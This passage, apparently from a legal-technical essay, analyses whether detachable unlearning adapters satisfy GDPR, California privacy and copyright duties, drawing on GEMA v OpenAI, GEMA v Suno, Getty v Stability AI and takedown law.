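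If the data turn out to be accurate, the controller can lift the restriction by removing the adapter it trained for that request, just as it can reverse a mistaken deletion.

When a person objects under Article 21, the controller must stop processing their data unless it has compelling legitimate grounds to continue. A successful objection is also a ground for erasure under Article 17(1). An adapter could protect the person while the controller weighs the objection, but if the objection succeeds, the adapter is no longer enough, except where retraining would be disproportionate and the CNIL's fallback applies.

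### California

California's Consumer Privacy Act lets residents ask a business to delete personal information it has collected from them. AB 1008, an amendment in force since January 2025, provides that personal information can exist in abstract digital formats, including AI systems capable of outputting it. This settles for California part of what European regulators have disputed, and Hamburg's position would be hard to maintain under that definition. In August 2024, before the amendment became law, Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) called Hamburg's finding controversial and raised the prospect of a transatlantic split.

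The Californian test depends on what a system can output, so a company that hosts a model with the adapter always on could argue that the system as a whole can no longer produce the information. But the base model on its server still can if someone runs it without the adapter, and the state's regulations require a business to either erase the information permanently and completely or deidentify or aggregate it. An adapter that an engineer can switch off is unlikely to count as permanent erasure.

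The right is also narrower than the European one for models trained on web pages, because it covers information collected from the person and the Act excludes much publicly available information. Someone whose details a developer scraped from a news site may therefore have no right to deletion, while a customer whose support chats a company used to train its model has a stronger claim. The business must pass a deletion request on to its service providers. It must also notify third parties to whom it sold or shared the information, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. This resembles Article 19, but a free download from a public hub may not count as selling or sharing under the Act, so the developer of an open model might not have to notify the people who downloaded it.

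## Whether an adapter satisfies copyright duties

Reproducing a protected work in a model's answers can infringe copyright. The model's weights can also infringe if the law treats them as a copy of the work, even if nobody prompts the model for it. A forgetting adapter can stop the model from reproducing the work, but it leaves the base weights W unchanged, so W would still infringe if it is an unlawful copy. Courts in Munich and London have reached different results on whether weights can be a copy, and both rulings have been appealed.

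### GEMA v OpenAI: lyrics held in the weights

GEMA, the society that licenses music for German songwriters, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". Both sides accepted that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the lyrics but disagreed about whether the models contained them. On 11 November 2025, the Regional Court Munich I ruled mostly for GEMA.

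According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, the court inferred from ChatGPT's answers that the models contained song lyrics in some form. Simple requests for a song's lyrics or chorus returned long passages almost word for word, and the passages were too long and complex to be a coincidence. The court held that fixing a work as numerical probabilities can be copying, and that GEMA didn't have to show which weights held which line.

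OpenAI relied on the exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to analyse them automatically. The court found that the exception covers copies made while preparing training data, but not the training itself (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). Memorised lyrics stay in the finished model and serve no further analysis, according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*.

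OpenAI also argued that its users were responsible for the outputs they requested. Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* reports that the court disagreed because OpenAI had chosen the training data and trained the models, and the prompts were simple. A developer who ships an adapter could use this reasoning in its defence, since a user who deliberately detaches the adapter does more than type a simple prompt. The defence is weaker for an open model, where running the base model without the adapter is the ordinary way to use it.

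In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the Regional Court of Munich I granted an injunction, information and damages (Taylor Wessing, *Regional Court of Munich I*, 2025). OpenAI must not reproduce the song lyrics in dispute or store them on any infrastructure in Germany, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, which lists an appeal as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reports OpenAI's main objection that models learn statistical relationships and don't store copies anyone could retrieve.

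### What an adapter would change in Munich

A forgetting adapter might stop simple prompts from producing the lyrics, and a claimant outside the company would then lose its best evidence. But the adapter wouldn't remove the copy the court found. As with personal data, the developer's own tests of the adapter would probably prove that W contains the lyrics.

Even stopping a chatbot from reciting lyrics takes more than making them less likely. The Munich court noted that the tokens of the memorised text often had probabilities close to 100 per cent. Suppose each of the 50 tokens in a chorus has a probability of 98 per cent, given the ones before it. A chatbot that picks tokens at random according to their probabilities recites the chorus perfectly in 36 per cent of attempts. If an adapter lowers each probability to 80 per cent, the rate falls to about one attempt in 70,000. But a chatbot that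 always picks the likeliest token would still recite the chorus perfectly, because no alternative can have a probability above 20 per cent. The adapter has to make the right token less likely than another candidate, often enough that nobody would recognise the song.

Getting a few words of a lyric wrong isn't enough to avoid infringement. ChatGPT had invented parts of some lyrics, mostly near the beginning or end, and the court still found the originals recognisable. An adapter trained on substitute answers, as in LUNE, could turn a correct lyric into one with several wrong lines, which might infringe just as much. The court dismissed GEMA's claim that attributing altered lyrics to the songwriters violated their personality rights.

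The same court went further in a later case. GEMA sued Suno, whose service generates songs from text prompts, over six compositions. Mondaq's *GEMA v. Suno* reports that on 31 July 2026 the court ruled that a stored work is an unlawful copy if a simple open-ended prompt can retrieve all of it, even when the service doesn't display it. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) adds that the court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also discard some detail but are still copies. The court found four infringements, including memorisation in the model and offering the model to the public. Suno has said it will appeal.

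The test in the Suno case gives a company that hosts its model its best argument for an adapter. If a work counts as stored only when a simple prompt can retrieve it, and no customer's prompt can, the company could say that the deployed system holds no copy. A claimant would answer that the test concerns the model, and that a simple prompt can still retrieve the work from W once a member of staff switches the adapter off. On this view, the adapter suppresses the output without removing the copy. The claimant's argument seems stronger, but neither ruling dealt with a detachable correction.

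### Getty Images v Stability AI: a model that never held the pictures

Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, which Stability had trained partly on Getty's photographs. By the end of the trial, Getty had dropped two of its main copyright claims. It dropped the training claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It dropped the output claim because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the allegedly infringing images, which gave Getty most of what it could have won. Stability blocked those prompts without changing the model's weights or training an adapter.

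In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), heard in the High Court of Justice, Getty kept a claim that Stability had imported and distributed its model, Stable Diffusion, as an "infringing copy". British law defines this to include an article whose making would have infringed copyright if it had taken place in the United Kingdom. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an intangible electronic file can be an article. But she held that an article can be an infringing copy only if it has contained a copy, and that Stable Diffusion's weights, the product of patterns learned from the pictures, never had.

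The evidence on whether the model stores training images was one-sided. Stability's expert compared about 220 terabytes of training images with a 3.44-gigabyte model file and concluded that the model couldn't store them all. But a file that size could hold about 34,000 pictures of 100 kilobytes each, so the comparison doesn't rule out that it stores some. Experts on both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce nearly identical copies of training images. However, Getty didn't claim that the model had memorised any of its works, and the judge recorded no evidence that it had.

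The Suno ruling contradicts this one less directly than the Freelance says, because GEMA proved that the model could recite its works and Getty made no such allegation. If a claimant showed that a model could recite one of its works, an English court could follow Smith's reasoning and still find that the weights contained a copy.

Smith relied on a 2004 case in which a games console's memory chip was an infringing copy only while it held the copied data. By analogy, a model that had memorised a picture would stop being an infringing copy once its weights no longer contained the picture. A developer who merged the adapter into W and showed that nobody could recover the picture might benefit from this rule, but one who left W intact and attached an adapter wouldn't, because W would still contain the picture.

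Smith found that downloading weights from Hugging Face in the United Kingdom would count as importing them, and that there had been many such downloads, perhaps millions. Using a service hosted abroad would not count as importing, because the customer never receives the model. A company that only hosts its model outside the country therefore faces little risk from this claim in England, and an adapter could deal with the model's outputs.

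On 16 December 2025, the High Court of Justice gave Getty permission to appeal in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025). Justice Smith called the point novel and important, and said reasonable lawyers might disagree about it. According to Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a key question is whether a model must store an actual copy to be an infringing copy. The case had reached the Court of Appeal by late 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. No judgment seems to have followed yet.

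If Getty wins, a model could still infringe after unlearning has perfectly removed every picture, because Getty's theory depends on how Stability made the weights, not on what they now contain. Only a model trained without the pictures would clearly avoid infringement.

| View of the weights | Outputs | Weights on the company's own server | Weights offered for download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich: a memorised work is a copy | An adapter can stop them | Infringe if the server is in Germany | Probably infringe, with or without an adapter |
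| High Court: only weights that have contained a copy infringe | An adapter can stop them | No importation if the server is abroad | Lawful on the facts in Getty; undecided for a memorised work |
| Getty's argument on appeal: unlicensed copying in training is enough | An adapter can stop them | No importation if the server is abroad | Infringe, however much the model has forgotten |

### Whether the adapter file is itself a copy

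To train a forgetting adapter on a song, the developer normally has to copy the lyrics into the forget set. On Getty's theory, the adapter would be an infringing copy for the same reason the model is. A songwriter who asks the developer to make the model forget a song will presumably permit that copying, so the problem mainly affects developers who train adapters without being asked.

If an adapter was made by learning the forget set and subtracting the result, anyone can reverse the sign of one of its matrices to get an adapter that makes the base model better at reciting the lyrics. On the Munich court's reasoning, the original adapter might therefore be a fixation of the lyrics too, and publishing it could spread what the developer meant to suppress. Nobody seems to have brought a case about this.

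### The United States

The US Copyright Act defines copies as material objects from which people can perceive or reproduce a work, either directly or with the aid of a machine. If the base weights W contain a lyric, a computer can still reproduce it by running W without the adapter, so it is hard to argue that the adapter stops W from being a copy.

In its report on generative AI training, released in pre-publication form in May 2025, the US Copyright Office took the view that copying a model's weights may infringe if the model has memorised a substantial amount of protected expression, even when the person copying them had no part in the training. That would include the owners of fine-tunes and the volunteers who make quantised copies. The report advises courts but doesn't bind them.

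American law excuses some copying as fair use. In the same report, the Office thought that effective safeguards against infringing outputs could count in a developer's favour when a court weighs how much of a work the developer used. An adapter could therefore indirectly help to excuse the copy in the weights, though apparently not under German law. It would help much less with a downloadable model, because users can run it without the adapter.

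The June 2025 federal ruling in Bartz v. Anthropic shows how a court might approach this question. Judge William Alsup assumed for his decision that Anthropic's models had kept compressed copies of the plaintiffs' books, but he still ruled that training on the books was fair use. The plaintiffs hadn't alleged that any infringing text reached users, and Anthropic had placed filtering software between the model and its customers. No American court seems to have decided, after full argument, whether weights are copies.

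Music publishers are pursuing a separate case against Anthropic over song lyrics. In January 2025, a court approved an agreement requiring Anthropic to keep its existing guardrails against reciting lyrics during the case. krone.at's *Anthropic* describes a later hearing on fair use, where the judge did not rule immediately. The publishers' lawyer argued that users had asked Claude for synthetic lyrics nearly 120,000 times in six months, and that such lyrics compete with human songwriters. A forgetting adapter can't address this problem, because a model that has forgotten every existing song can still write new ones.

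### Takedown notices to hosts

Model hubs store files that their users upload. In the United States, section 512(c) of the Copyright Act protects such a host from paying damages for its users' infringement if it quickly removes the material or disables access to it after a valid notice. The notice must identify the work and the infringing material, and state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. The uploader can send a counter-notice, and the host then normally restores the file within 10 to 14 business days unless the sender of the original notice sues.

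Publishing a forgetting adapter beside the base model gains a hub almost nothing under this law. Suppose a publisher notifies the hub that the model recites one of its songs, and the hub links to an adapter but leaves W online. The hub has neither removed the material nor disabled access to it. If a court then found W to be a copy, the hub would have lost its protection, though the publisher would still have to prove the hub liable. If the court found that W wasn't a copy, the hub would not have needed the adapter.

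The European Union's Digital Services Act has a similar rule. Under Article 6, a host isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but once it learns of the content, it must act quickly to remove it or disable access. Article 16 requires hosts to accept notices, but a notice establishes knowledge only if a careful host could tell from it, without a detailed legal examination, that the content is illegal. This is an obstacle for a publisher complaining about weights, because courts disagree about whether weights infringe. Since the two Munich rulings, a notice in Germany would be much stronger if the publisher included a simple prompt and the lyrics it produces than if the publisher only claimed that the model was trained on the song.

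The hub could replace W with the merged model, W + BA, which would at least remove the file the publisher complained about. Whether the new file still contains the song would depend on how well the unlearning resists attempts to extract it. The replacement also wouldn't affect fine-tunes and quantised copies of W. A notice applies to the files it identifies, so the publisher would have to find these separately, and most models on Hugging Face don't name a parent. American hosts must also have a policy for terminating repeat infringers, so a volunteer who has uploaded hundreds of quantised models could lose their account because of material that came from someone else's training data.

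No widely reported takedown notice seems to have demanded the removal of a base model, or an adapter, because a memorised work could be extracted from it. Notices about models have mostly concerned other issues. In March 2023, Meta sent GitHub a notice over a program that helped people download the leaked weights of its LLaMA model, but Meta was asserting its own rights in the weights, not those of the writers whose work was used to train it. Hugging Face has withdrawn Books3, a dataset of pirated books, after reports of infringement, but a dataset of complete books is plainly a copy.

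When a hub also runs models for its visitors, its own servers produce the answers, and the protection for stored files may not cover those answers. A forgetting adapter would be useful here, although the hub could also block the output with a filter.

### What a court can order

An adapter suits an injunction that forbids only the output of protected text. But a German court can fine a company up to €250,000 for each breach, so a low average failure rate may not be enough. If customers request a protected lyric 100,000 times a month and the adapter fails 0.1 per cent of the time, the service still outputs the lyric 100 times a month.

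The order against OpenAI also forbids storage in Germany. Based on Hogan Lovells' summary, a company could try to comply by keeping W on servers abroad and attaching an adapter for German users. The Suno ruling makes that riskier, because the court found infringement through training in the United States and treated offering the model to the public as a separate infringement.

A court order to destroy copies would be as bad for a developer who relies on an adapter as a regulator's order to delete the model. Section 503 of the US Copyright Act lets a court order the destruction or "other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies and of articles used to reproduce them. The second category could cover weights even if a court decided that they weren't copies. The EU's 2004 directive on enforcing intellectual property rights also provides for destruction, but requires courts to consider proportionality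 and third parties' interests. A developer could argue that destroying a model with thousands of descendants because of nine songs is disproportionate, and offer to merge the forgetting adapter and delete W instead. An offer to keep W and use a detachable adapter would be much less convincing.

The outcomes so far have not required anyone to destroy a model still in use. Stability gave the High Court a voluntary undertaking, and Smith noted that the company had already retired all versions of the models concerned. To settle Bartz v Anthropic, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated book files it had downloaded, but not its models.

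### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, lets them show how they do so. Its copyright chapter asks signatories to use appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards to stop their models from reproducing protected training content unlawfully. They must also forbid infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, warn users against them in the documentation.

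An adapter fits this duty best because the duty concerns outputs and requires only proportionate measures. The commitment applies both when the developer uses the model in its own products and when it supplies the model to another company. An adapter that the other company may leave off seems a weak safeguard unless the contract requires its use. The code doesn't settle whether weights are copies, so a signatory that follows it can still lose a case like GEMA's. Meta, one of the largest publishers of open weights, declined to sign the code.

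### Whether suppression is enough

In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Cooper, Bogen and colleagues distinguish removing information from suppressing it, and warn against treating a model as equivalent to its outputs. They point out that neither removal nor suppression settles the copyright question. No algorithm decides when two works are legally too similar, so a developer can't just train an adapter until it passes a legal similarity test.

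The best argument for adapters is that copyright law requires less than unlearning researchers aim for. It protects the expression in a work but not its facts, ideas or style, so a model may still know a novel's plot as long as it doesn't reproduce the text. Matching a model retrained without the novel, which wouldn't know the plot either, is therefore stricter than the law requires. Rights holders also often care most about stopping the output. Getty, for example, dropped its output claim once Stability had blocked the prompts. On this view, a well-tested adapter on a hosted model can give a rights holder most of what a lawsuit over outputs would.

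The reply is much weaker for the weights. On the Munich view, copyright requires the model to lose a novel's text, though not every influence of the novel, and W still contains the text. The reply also assumes that the model forgets the passages that matter in court. With one of Abitante and colleagues' merged adapters, the model still reproduced some of the text of the Harry Potter novels. Those passages might be enough for a claim, and a claimant would need to find only one.
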